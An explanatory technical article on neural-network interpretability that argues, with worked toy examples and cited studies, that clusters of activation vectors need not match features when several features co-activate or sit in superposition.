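# Why clusters of neural network activations need not correspond to features when features are in superposition

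## Activations, features, superposition and clustering

Clustering is one of the oldest ways of studying artificial neural networks. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the list of numbers that one layer produces for each input, and uses an algorithm to group lists that lie close together. If one group holds mostly place names, the layer may represent the property of being a place name, but whether that follows depends on how the layer stores what it represents. Much recent research assumes a scheme called superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has numbers.

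A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a new set of numbers for every token. An activation vector is the list of d numbers that a layer produces for one token or one input. It is a point in a d-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls activation space. In large language models, d is usually at most a few thousand.

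### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents and can use, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog's snout. No definition satisfies everyone, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features rather than a third one. The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure nobody has yet named. They lean towards the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular. The second definition can also mislead people interpreting clusters, because a person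 may be able to name what a group of inputs has in common even if the network makes no use of it.

The usual working model is that features are directions. Each feature i has a direction v_i, a vector of length 1 in activation space, and on a given input it has a strength a_i. The activation vector is then the sum

x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n,

where n is the number of features the layer represents. On any one input most strengths are zero, and k stands for the number that are not. For the word "Paris" at the start of a French sentence, the active features might include one for capital cities, one for French text and one for sentence openings, and the activation vector would be the sum of those arrows, each stretched by its strength. When several features are active on the same input in this way, they co-activate.

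This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues point to the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen", and to a practical advantage: a neuron in the next layer can, in a single step, pick out a feature stored along a direction. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear. The linear model is an approximation. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found the months of the year laid out in a circle, and *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods built on single directions scatter such concepts over many unrelated entries.

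### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a layer linearly represents n features with n > d, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. Feature 1 can be read off an activation vector x by taking the inner product of x with v_1, but the result is a_1 plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to v_1. These extra contributions are called interference.

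Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They assign red, green and blue (n = 3) to directions 120 degrees apart in a plane (d = 2): (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). A pure green of strength 1 produces a reading of −1/2 along the red direction, although it contains no red. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so any later computation receives the same input for both. If each colour may use at most two of the three primaries, each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of strengths. This restriction excludes salmon and white, which use all three. Superposition depends on this kind of sparsity, in which the number of active features k is small compared with the total number n.

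Prieto and colleagues define superposition formally by two conditions. Each feature's direction must be non-orthogonal to at least one other feature's direction, and some decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a small error. Without the second condition, one could pick any number of directions and call them all features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and observe that a set of d or fewer features can also satisfy it, so whether n > d has to be checked separately.

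Crowding causes less overlap in high dimensions than the colour example suggests. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest inner product between any two, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) (the Welch bound). This minimum is 1/2 for three directions in a plane, which is the overlap of the three colours, and about 0.015 for 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. A trained network need not reach the minimum, but the bound allows many directions to be nearly orthogonal.

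There is some evidence that real language models fit in more feature directions than they have dimensions, with little interference. These models handle more than fifty thousand tokens in a few thousand dimensions at most. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It analyzes the matrix that turns each model's final activation vector into scores for the next token, in which each row is a direction for one token. The average squared overlap between rows shrank roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as one would expect of many directions packed into a small space with little interference. The analysis uses tokens as a stand-in for features, so it is less direct evidence about the more abstract features of the middle layers, whose directions nobody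 knows in advance.

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, though people often confuse them. An example from Shi and colleagues separates the two. In it, a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron, so that v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), either feature alone moves both neurons away from zero, so each neuron now responds to both features. But there is no superposition, because the layer has two dimensions for its two features. The inner product of the two directions is still zero, so the inner product of x with v_1 is exactly a_1, regardless of feature 2's strength. Rotating back restores one neuron per feature.

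Superposition implies that some neurons respond to several features, because there are more features than neurons. But such a neuron is only weak evidence of superposition, since the choice of axes alone can produce one. Clustering does not depend on that choice, because a rotation leaves all distances between activation vectors unchanged.

### k-means and cosine similarity

The most common clustering algorithm is k-means. The k in its name is the number of clusters, written K here to distinguish it from the number of active features. The user chooses K and picks K initial centroids, often vectors drawn at random from the data. The algorithm then assigns every vector to its nearest centroid, replaces each centroid with the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no vector changes cluster.

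In a one-dimensional example (d = 1), the data are 1, 2, 6 and 7, K is 2, and the starting centroids are 1 and 2. In the first round, the algorithm assigns 1 to the first centroid and 2, 6 and 7 to the second, which moves to their mean, 5. In the second round, 2 is closer to 1 than to 5, so it moves to the first cluster, and the centroids become 1.5 and 6.5. A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with the clusters {1, 2} and {6, 7}.

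Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids, so the procedure eventually stops, though not always at the best grouping. Take the four vectors (0, 0), (0, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2). If the first two are the starting centroids, k-means pairs (0, 0) with (5, 0) and (0, 2) with (5, 2) and stops there, with a total of 25. If it starts from (0, 0) and (5, 0), it pairs (0, 0) with (0, 2) and (5, 0) with (5, 2), with a total of 4. In practice, people run k-means several times from different starting centroids.

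Each vector ends up in exactly one cluster. A cluster's centroid is an average, so it need not resemble any activation the network produces. This is one reason Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, builds clusters around actual activation vectors.

Hierarchical clustering is an older alternative. It usually starts with each vector as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at some height gives a set of clusters.

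All of these methods need a measure of closeness, such as ordinary distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The two measures can rank vectors differently. The cosine similarity between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96, while between (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because the second vector is twice the first. But (4, 3) is closer to (3, 4) by ordinary distance, at about 1.4, than (6, 8) is, at 5. If all vectors have length 1, the two measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance between two vectors is then 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

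Rumbelow prefers cosine similarity because, if features are directions, the angle between two activation vectors should matter rather than their size. But activation vectors in language models tend to share a large common component, which can make them look similar. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine similarity 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995, even though the difference between them is unchanged. Rumbelow therefore subtracts a common centre from all vectors before comparing them.

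The main alternative to clustering is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the network being studied.

### Who has read layers by clustering

Clustering activations goes back at least to NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, recorded the activations of its 80 hidden neurons on a thousand words it had not seen in training, averaged them for each of 48 speech sounds, and grouped the averages hierarchically. The first split separated vowels from consonants, with two sounds on the wrong side. The vowels then split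 by whether a speaker forms them at the front or back of the mouth, and after that by tongue height. The consonants grouped more by spelling than by articulation, so sounds often written with a "t" were grouped together.

Rosenberg also ran a factor analysis on ten of the vowels. Unlike clustering, factor analysis assumes that the data arise from weighted sums of a few underlying quantities. It yielded three factors, which Rosenberg interpreted as lowness, backness and frontness, and which together accounted for 68% of the variance. The two analyses broadly agreed, but the clustering tree places each vowel on one branch, while the factor analysis gives it a score on every factor.

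The best-known early study is *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). Elman trained a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous hidden state back in along with each new word, to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. The vocabulary had 29 words, coded so that no word resembled any other. After training, Elman saved the vector of 150 hidden activations at each of about 27,000 word positions, averaged the vectors for each distinct word, and clustered the averages. Elman had not given the network any word categories, but the clusters separated verbs from nouns. They also divided verbs by whether they take an object, and nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans apart from other animals.

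A footnote in the paper records Tony Plate's objection that the average hidden states of words in one category would resemble one another even in a network that had learned nothing, because hidden states depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category follow similar words. Elman therefore clustered all the individual states without averaging and reported the same tree, with no occurrence of a word on another word's branch. This answers only part of the objection. Every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same input, so its states would probably be close together in an untrained network too. Clustering the states of an untrained network would have been a better test. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, so a single state reflected both the word and its position.

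Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland soon applied the method in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), using a network of the same design, which Elman had described before the 1990 paper appeared. They trained the network on strings from a small artificial grammar, and the clusters of its hidden states reflected the whole path taken through the grammar so far.

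Three decades later, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did something similar at a larger scale with BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They used hierarchical clustering to sort the activation vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters per layer, and called the meaningful clusters "latent concepts". Annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them, or 87%, to be meaningful. Some clusters were very specific. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages and decimal numbers used for sums of money formed separate clusters. Many clusters needed more than one label, such as one whose words were both hyphenated and adjectives. Annotators judged whether a person could see what the words in a cluster had in common, so the 87% measures how readable the clusters are, not whether BERT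 uses those properties.

Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for later large language models, but clustering returned in 2026 with Rumbelow's partitions and the work of Shafran and colleagues, who start from k-means centroids and then model how the vectors vary around each one. The clusters are again easy to name. But k-means assigns each activation vector to a single cluster, while under the working model each vector is a sum of several features. This raises the question of when we can learn from a cluster which features a layer represents.

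## The argument from superposition, and the part played by several features being active at once

The argument against reading features off clusters has four premises:

1. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
2. On a typical input, several features are active.
3. The layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
4. A clustering algorithm puts each activation vector into exactly one group.

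Clusters need not correspond to features, though in some layers the two may coincide. Superposition and co-activation do not contribute equally to this conclusion, and which one is responsible affects where clusters can be trusted. If superposition causes the mismatch, clusters should be reliable guides to features in any layer that has dimensions to spare, but if co-activation causes it, they are unreliable even there.

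### Support for the premises

The first premise is the working model of features as directions, which has known exceptions such as the circle of months. The second premise fits the earlier example of "Paris", and *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives a similar example for "Canada", with features such as "North America" and "starts with C". The packing of token directions in language models gives some support to the third premise.

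The number of features active on a typical token, k, is harder to establish. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an activation as a mixture of a small number of features, out of the millions or even billions that a language model can probably detect. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million latents on Google's Gemma 3 models, and aimed for averages of 10 to 150 active latents per token. They chose these targets before training, so the targets reflect what the researchers thought workable and do not measure k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most autoencoders in use allow too few active latents, which would mean that k is larger than the usual settings imply. Their test gives the right number in toy models, and in the language model Gemma-2-2b it gives roughly the number at which latents best detect known concepts.

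The fourth premise follows from what clustering is. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012), in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, distinguish two ways of grouping data points. In a partition, every point belongs to exactly one group. In what they call a feature allocation, a point may belong to any finite number of groups, including none, just as a photograph may show several animals or no animals. For six data points, {1, 3, 4}, {2}, {5, 6} is a partition. The groups {2, 3}, {2, 4, 6}, {3}, {3} form a feature allocation in which point 3 belongs to three groups and points 1 and 5 belong to none. Every partition is a feature allocation, but most feature allocations are not partitions. Probabilistic clustering may leave open which group a point came from, but it usually assumes that the point came from only one.

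### Which premises the conclusion needs

Suppose a feature for French text and a feature for capital cities are both active on "Paris" in a French sentence, and each is also active on inputs where the other is not. If the inputs that activate each feature formed their own cluster, "Paris" would belong to two clusters, but a partition puts each input in only one. So for at least one of the features, no cluster contains exactly the inputs that activate it.

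This proof uses only two premises, that several features can be active at once and that clustering puts each activation in exactly one group. It doesn't depend on directions, sums or the number of dimensions, so it holds for a layer with two features and a thousand dimensions as well as for one with more features than dimensions.

Hierarchical clustering solves part of the problem. In the uncut tree, a small group can sit inside a larger one, so the tree can represent both a feature for animals and a feature for dogs. But any two branches are either nested or share no members, so the tree can't represent both French text and capital cities, which overlap only partly.

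The other two premises determine where the activation vectors lie, and therefore which groups an algorithm returns and how easily someone could recover the features from those groups. Four cases in a plane (d = 2) show the effect of each premise separately. In each case, a feature is either off (strength 0) or on (strength 1).

| Feature directions | Features (n) | Active on an input (k) | Superposition | Distinct activation vectors |
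|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular axes | 2 | 1 | No | 2 |
| Corners of a pentagon | 5 | 1 | Yes | 5 |
| Two perpendicular axes | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | No | 4 |
| Corners of a pentagon | 5 | 1 or 2 | Yes | 15 |

### One feature at a time

If two features are perpendicular and exactly one is active at a time, every activation vector is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). K-means with K = 2 then returns one cluster per feature.

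Even here, the match depends on the strengths being similar. If they vary, each feature produces a line of points running out from the origin, and the weak ends of the lines nearly meet. The point (0.1, 0) is 0.9 away from (1, 0), which has the same feature, but only 0.14 away from (0, 0.1), which has the other. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

Superposition alone does not prevent clusters from corresponding to features. Five features can be in superposition in the same plane, with directions v_1 to v_5 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.309 and the others −0.809, so the features interfere with one another. But if only one feature is active at a time, there are only five activation vectors, one at each corner, and k-means with K = 5 can return one cluster per feature.

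Networks can learn the pentagon arrangement in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually on, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was off 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon. If the features are independent, 90% sparsity means that exactly one feature is on for about 33% of inputs and two or more are on for about 8%. So even in the data that produced the pentagon, about a fifth of the inputs with any feature on had more than one on.

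An image classifier with more classes than dimensions in its last layer is a closer match to the one-at-a-time case. Late in training, such networks often map all the training images of a class to nearly the same point in that layer, which researchers call neural collapse. Early work covered networks with at most one more class than dimensions, where the class points can all be equally far apart. Jiang, Qu and colleagues extended it to larger numbers of classes in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023). They cut the last layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to 10 dimensions and trained the network on 100 classes of pictures. When they set a training parameter called the temperature low, the spread within each class shrank towards zero, which left 100 tight clusters in 10 dimensions, one per class. The class directions approached an arrangement in which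 each is as far as possible from any weighted average of the others.

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) describe such arrangements in an idealised model of training at very low temperature in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*. In two dimensions the classes form a regular polygon, so five classes give the pentagon. They prove that, for d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions, the best arrangements are exactly those in which no two class directions form an acute angle.

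Clusters correspond to class features here because each training picture has only one class, so only one class feature is active at a time. The result also covers only the last layer and the training pictures, and does not extend to properties such as fur or grass, which many classes share and earlier layers may represent.

Tidy clusters can also come from a network that has learned no general features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy networks with two hidden dimensions on inputs with 10,000 features, each active in about one in a thousand inputs. When the training set was small, the activation vectors of its T examples sat at the corners of a regular T-sided polygon, while the feature directions were scattered irregularly. With five examples, the activations would look like the pentagon of five features, but each cluster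 would be a single memorised example.

When the training set had many thousands of examples, the network represented five features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The activation vectors also formed a pentagon, because most inputs had at most one of those five features active. The rare inputs with more appeared as outliers. An average input had about ten of the 10,000 features active, but k counts only the features that the layer represents, so it was almost always 0 or 1.

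In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that toy networks switch from memorising examples to representing features once the training data contain each feature roughly ten times. He also obtained a mixture of the two when one example appeared five times among 30,000, with that example at one corner and features at the other four. Henighan and colleagues call memorised examples "data point features", and by that definition the clusters still match features. But a researcher who clusters activations usually wants properties that recur across inputs, and the shape of the clusters does not show whether they correspond to such properties or to memorised examples.

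### Two features on separate axes

The two perpendicular features from earlier are not in superposition, and their directions do not interfere. If they switch on and off independently, each on half the time, the activation vector is equally likely to be (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

With K = 4, k-means can put each of the four points in its own cluster: neither feature on, only feature 1 on, only feature 2 on, and both on. The inputs with feature 1 on are split between two clusters, as are those with feature 2 on. Two of the centroids lie along the feature directions, but another is at (1, 1), and we can't tell from the clusters alone that this one is a combination of features while the other two are individual features.

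With K = 2, the best grouping separates the inputs by one feature and ignores the other. Splitting by either feature leaves a total squared distance of 1 over the four points, so the starting centroids determine which split the algorithm finds. If feature 1 had strength 2 when on, splitting by feature 1 would still leave a total of 1, while splitting by feature 2 would leave 4. The algorithm would then favour feature 1 because it is larger, whether or not the network relies on it more.

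Raising K helps only while the number of feature combinations is small. Ten independent on-off features already have 1,024 combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe superposition as a regime in which the patterns of active features far outnumber the features. If ten of 16,000 features are active at a time, there are more than 10^35 possible patterns, so no dataset could contain a cluster for each.

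Trained classifiers behave this way when pictures can have more than one label. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the last-layer activations for each combination of labels collapse to their own point. Pictures labelled "bird", pictures labelled "cat" and pictures labelled both form three clusters, and the centre of the third is a scaled average of the other two. With ten labels and at most two per picture, there can be 55 clusters for ten features.

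The layer has room to place all the single-label centres at equal angles, so crowding plays no part in this. With ten labels, the cosine similarity between any two of these centres is −1/9. The centre for "bird and cat" then has a similarity of 2/3 with "bird" and with "cat", and −1/6 with every other label, so it stays close to the labels it combines. Li and colleagues predict a new picture's labels by finding the nearest centre, and report better accuracy than with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. Their method works because they know which labels belong to each centre, but a researcher clustering a language model's activations doesn't know this. Dalvi and colleagues reported a cluster of words in BERT that were both hyphenated and adjectives. It may be a combination of this kind, but we can't tell from the cluster alone.

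A dictionary method can fail for a similar reason if it allows too few active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from five features, with two active on average. The features were mutually orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions, so here too they were not in superposition. A sparse autoencoder that allowed two active latents per input on average learned all five directions. When they allowed only 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct directions even when it started from them. The latents for four of the features each came to include part of the fifth, which tended to occur with those four.

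### Two features in the pentagon

In the pentagon, adding two feature directions can produce the direction of a third. Directions v_1 and v_3 are 144 degrees apart and v_2 lies halfway between them, so v_1 + v_3 points along v_2. The sum has length 2 cos 72°, or about 0.618.

An input with features 1 and 3 on therefore has a cosine similarity of 1 with an input that has only feature 2 on, although they share no features. Its similarity with an input that has only feature 1 on is 0.309, although both have feature 1 on. If the directions were perpendicular, the sum of two features would have a similarity of 0.707 with each. Euclidean distance is misleading in the same way, since v_1 + v_3 is 0.382 from v_2 but 1 from both v_1 and v_3. If the cluster centers are the five corners, k-means assigns the input with features 1 and 3 on to feature 2's cluster. A plane exaggerates the effect, because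 the directions in a large model can be much closer to perpendicular.

Each of the five pairs of non-neighbouring features likewise produces an activation in the direction of the feature between them. Each of the five pairs of neighbours produces an activation of length 1.618, halfway between their two directions. If all 15 combinations are equally common and K is 10, the best k-means grouping has five clusters that each join a single feature with the pair made up of its two neighbours, and five clusters that each contain one pair of neighbouring features.

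Superposition also makes the features harder to recover. When two features are perpendicular, anyone who finds their axes can recover both exactly by splitting the inputs at one half along each axis. But no rotation can put five features on two axes, and splitting along a feature's own direction also fails. The reading along v_1 is 0.191 when features 1 and 3 are on, but 0.618 when features 2 and 5 are on and feature 1 is off, so no threshold along v_1 separates the inputs with feature 1 from those without it.

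Sparse decoders also fail on this input. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues reads features by taking the inner product of the activation vector with each direction, adding a bias, and setting negative results to zero. With only feature 2 on, the inner products are 1 for feature 2, 0.309 for features 1 and 3, and −0.809 for features 4 and 5. A bias of −0.309 correctly leaves only feature 2. With features 1 and 3 on, the inner products are 0.191 for each of them, 0.618 for feature 2, and −0.5 for features 4 and 5. The same bias leaves only feature 2, even though it is off, and removes features 1 and 3.

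If strengths can vary, no decoder can do better from the activation vector alone, because feature 2 at strength 0.618 gives exactly the same vector as features 1 and 3 at strength 1. A decoder that prefers the fewest active features will choose feature 2. So the pentagon doesn't show that sparse dictionaries succeed wherever clustering fails. If strengths can only be 0 or 1, the length of 0.618 shows that two features are active, and all 15 combinations are distinguishable in principle. Clustering with K = 15 could then separate them too, but each cluster would still correspond to a combination of features.

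How often this matters depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. When both are on, they cancel and the activation is 0, the same as when both are off. If each is on independently with probability p, they cancel with probability p². Shi and colleagues show that, with the features' own readout, storing both this way gives a smaller total error than storing only one whenever p is below one half.

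Clustering this example with K = 3 gives clusters at 1, −1 and 0. The cluster at 1 contains only inputs with feature 1 on, and it contains a fraction 1 − p of all inputs with feature 1 on, which is 95% if p = 0.05 and 50% if p = 0.5. So when the two features are rare, the clusters nearly match the features despite superposition.

But when there are many features, several can be on at once even if each is rare. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 independent features, each on for 1% of inputs. On average, an input has ten of them on. If a given feature is on, the probability that all the others are off is 0.99^999, or about 1 in 23,000, so almost no activation vector shows a feature by itself.

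### Composition and superposition

The pentagon with two features active combines superposition with composition. Composition is Olah's term, in *Distributed Representations* (2023), for representing a thing by activating several independent features, such as "green" and "square". People use "distributed representation" for both superposition and composition.

The more freely features can combine, the fewer of them a layer can represent. A layer of d on/off neurons has 2^d possible patterns. If n features can combine freely, they need 2^n patterns, so n cannot exceed d. If no two features ever occur together, each needs only one pattern, and n can be as large as 2^d, although reading them out then requires a nonlinear step. So the second and third premises of the argument can both hold only if combinations are limited. For example, 50 features with at most two active at once have 1,276 combinations.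 By this count alone, 11 on/off neurons would be enough, since they have 2,048 patterns, whereas 50 freely combining features need 50 neurons.

Olah illustrates the distinction with codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A local code has 16 neurons, one for each object. A compositional code has eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two are active for each object. A dense code represents each object with its own pattern over four neurons. Olah treats the features of the dense code as whole objects, such as "green square", rather than colours and shapes, because a code with maximal superposition cannot also use composition.

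In all three codes, each object has one activation vector, so clustering with K = 16 can return the same 16 groups. Each group corresponds to a feature in the local code and also in the dense code, which has as much superposition as possible. In the compositional code, which has no superposition, each group corresponds to a combination of two features.

A researcher can learn more about the code from the distances between the groups than from the groups themselves. In the local code, all 16 vectors are equally far apart, at 1.41. In the compositional code, two objects are 1.41 apart if they share a colour or a shape and 2 apart if they share neither. Naming the groups is less informative, because a researcher could label the clusters of red objects "red" without having found a feature. Similarly, Olah points out that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could detect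 "red" in the local code, which has a neuron for each red object but no feature for red itself.

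## How a cluster comes to mix several features or split one

Because k-means reduces squared distance, it first separates inputs by the features that move the activation vectors furthest. Weaker features appear only as subdivisions of those first clusters.

### The order in which features appear

Suppose a layer represents three features on orthogonal axes, so they don't interfere. When on, the feature for medical text has strength 3, the one for French has strength 1.5, and the one for the past tense has strength 0.5. Each is on for half of the inputs, independently of the others. Inputs without them are non-medical, English or in the present tense, respectively. The eight possible activation vectors are the corners of a box with sides 3, 1.5 and 0.5.

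An on/off feature of strength a that is on for a fraction p of the inputs adds a²p(1 − p) to the variance of the activations. Topic adds 2.25, language 0.5625 and tense 0.0625, for a total of 2.875. A grouping that fully separates the inputs by one feature explains the variance that feature adds.

| K | Best grouping | Explained variance | Where the French inputs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | By topic | 78% | Half of each cluster |
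| 3 | By topic, with one topic divided by language | 88% | One cluster of their own, and half of another |
| 4 | By topic and language | 98% | Two clusters |
| 8 | By topic, language and tense | 100% | Four clusters |

No row has a cluster containing exactly the French inputs. With two clusters, each mixes French and English. The centroid of the medical cluster, (3, 0.75, 0.25), has half the language strength of a French input, which matches no actual input. Four clusters separate the languages but split French medical text from other French text.

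From some starting centroids, such as (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0), k-means with K = 2 stops at a grouping by language instead. But this grouping explains only 20% of the variance, so running k-means repeatedly and keeping the result that explains the most variance would give the grouping by topic.

Ding and He proved in *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (2004) that, with K clusters, the k-means total is at least the total variance minus the variance along the first K − 1 principal components, which are the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. With K = 2 in the example, any grouping into two clusters must leave at least 2.875 − 2.25 = 0.625 unexplained, and the grouping by topic leaves exactly that amount.

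K-means separates rare features late, even if they are strong. A feature of strength 3 that is on for 1% of inputs has a variance of only 0.089, less than a sixth of the language feature's. To match the language feature, it would need a strength of about 7.5. K-means also tends to produce clusters of fairly similar size, which makes small groups less likely to get their own clusters. *Exploring the uniform effect of FCM clustering* reports the same tendency in fuzzy c-means, a variant that gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster, so allowing partial membership does not remove the tendency.

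A single feature can also be split into several clusters by strength. Suppose the medical feature is spread evenly between 2 and 4 when active. Dividing the medical inputs into a weak half and a strong half then removes 0.125 of variance, while dividing them by tense removes 0.031. K-means would therefore separate "slightly medical" from "very medical" text well before it separated past from present.

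Correlated features can also mix in the difference between two centroids. In one example, two features of strength 1 are each on half the time, and each is on for 80% of the inputs where the other is on. The best grouping with K = 2 separates the inputs by whether one of the features is on, so the clusters match that feature exactly. But the difference between the centroids is 1 along that feature's direction and 0.6 along the other's, so using it as the feature's direction would give a blend of the two.

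Superposition forces feature directions to overlap, and this overlap can produce clusters that match no feature. For example, 200 independent features, each as weak as tense, could all have an inner product of 0.3 with some common direction while being nearly orthogonal to one another, with inner products of only 0.09. Each feature has a variance of 0.0625, so together they contribute 200 × 0.0625 × 0.3², or 1.125, along the common direction, twice the variance of the language feature. Their sum has a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, and splitting such a distribution in half removes about 64% of its variance, or 0.72 here. Separating French from English would remove only 0.5625, so k-means would instead divide the inputs along the common direction, which belongs to none of the 200 features, and each of those features would be on in both clusters.

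### Variance and importance

This ordering would matter less if the features with the most variance were also the ones the network relied on most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property determined one output, so both had the same role.

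*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. When the activations were plotted on the first two principal components, they formed two clusters that matched the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's answers on the easy feature were still perfect, but its answers on the hard one fell to chance. Ding and He's result ties k-means with a small K to the same leading components, so this kind of clustering would very probably miss the hard feature too.

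The network did use the hard feature's direction. Shifting the activations along it flipped the network's output for the hard property without changing its output for the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than flipping the output for the easy property did.

Besides the effect of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues found that features had more variance if the network learned them earlier, if they were more common in the training data, or if they could take more values. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the hard and easy features but did not close it. However, in one type of image network, an object's shape had more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Nobody controls a large language model's training tasks in this way, so it would be hard to predict which features will dominate its clusters.

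### Exemplar Partitioning

The same ordering appears in a method that does not minimise squared distance. Exemplar Partitioning, which Rumbelow introduced in May 2026, builds its clusters, called regions, in a single pass over a stream of activation vectors:

1. From a sample of vectors, compute a common centre and a distance threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the distances between pairs of sampled vectors, and the user chooses the percentile.
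2. Subtract the centre from each incoming vector and divide the result by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Find the nearest stored vector, or exemplar, by cosine similarity. If it is within the threshold, the new vector joins its region.
4. Otherwise, store the new vector as the exemplar of a new region.
5. Stop when a whole batch of vectors (16,384 in the main runs) produces no new region.

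The user therefore sets how fine the partition is but doesn't choose the number of regions directly. In layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, a threshold at the tenth percentile gave 203 regions and one at the first percentile gave 20,295. The number also depends on the text, not just the network. At one fixed setting in layer 20, computer code produced 42 regions and chat produced 89.

Each region is centred on a fixed exemplar. Rumbelow found that when the centre was instead a running mean of the region's members, some regions drifted towards the average of all the data and took in most of the incoming activations.

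The drawback is that the regions depend on the order in which the vectors arrive. Suppose the threshold is an angle of 30 degrees and four vectors arrive at 0, 20, 45 and 35 degrees. The first starts a region and the second joins it. The third is too far away and starts a new region, which the fourth joins. If the vector at 20 degrees arrives first, all the others are within 30 degrees of it, and there is only one region. Rumbelow built the regions five times from the same text in different orders and matched each region to its counterparts in the other builds. The average cosine similarity between the means of matched regions was about 0.8 for the top 20% of regions by stability score and about 0.6 for the bottom 20%. The score is higher for regions with many members that point in similar directions.

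The method gives the same sequence as k-means on the box of topic, language and tense. Measured from the plain mean, all eight vectors have the same length, and the cosine similarity between two of them is 1 minus twice the share of variance due to the features on which they differ. It is 0.96 for two inputs that differ only in tense, 0.61 if they differ only in language, 0.57 if they differ in both, and −0.57 if they differ only in topic. A threshold of 0.5 gives two regions, one per topic. A threshold of 0.8 gives four, by topic and language, and 0.97 gives eight, one per vector, but no threshold gives a single region for French.

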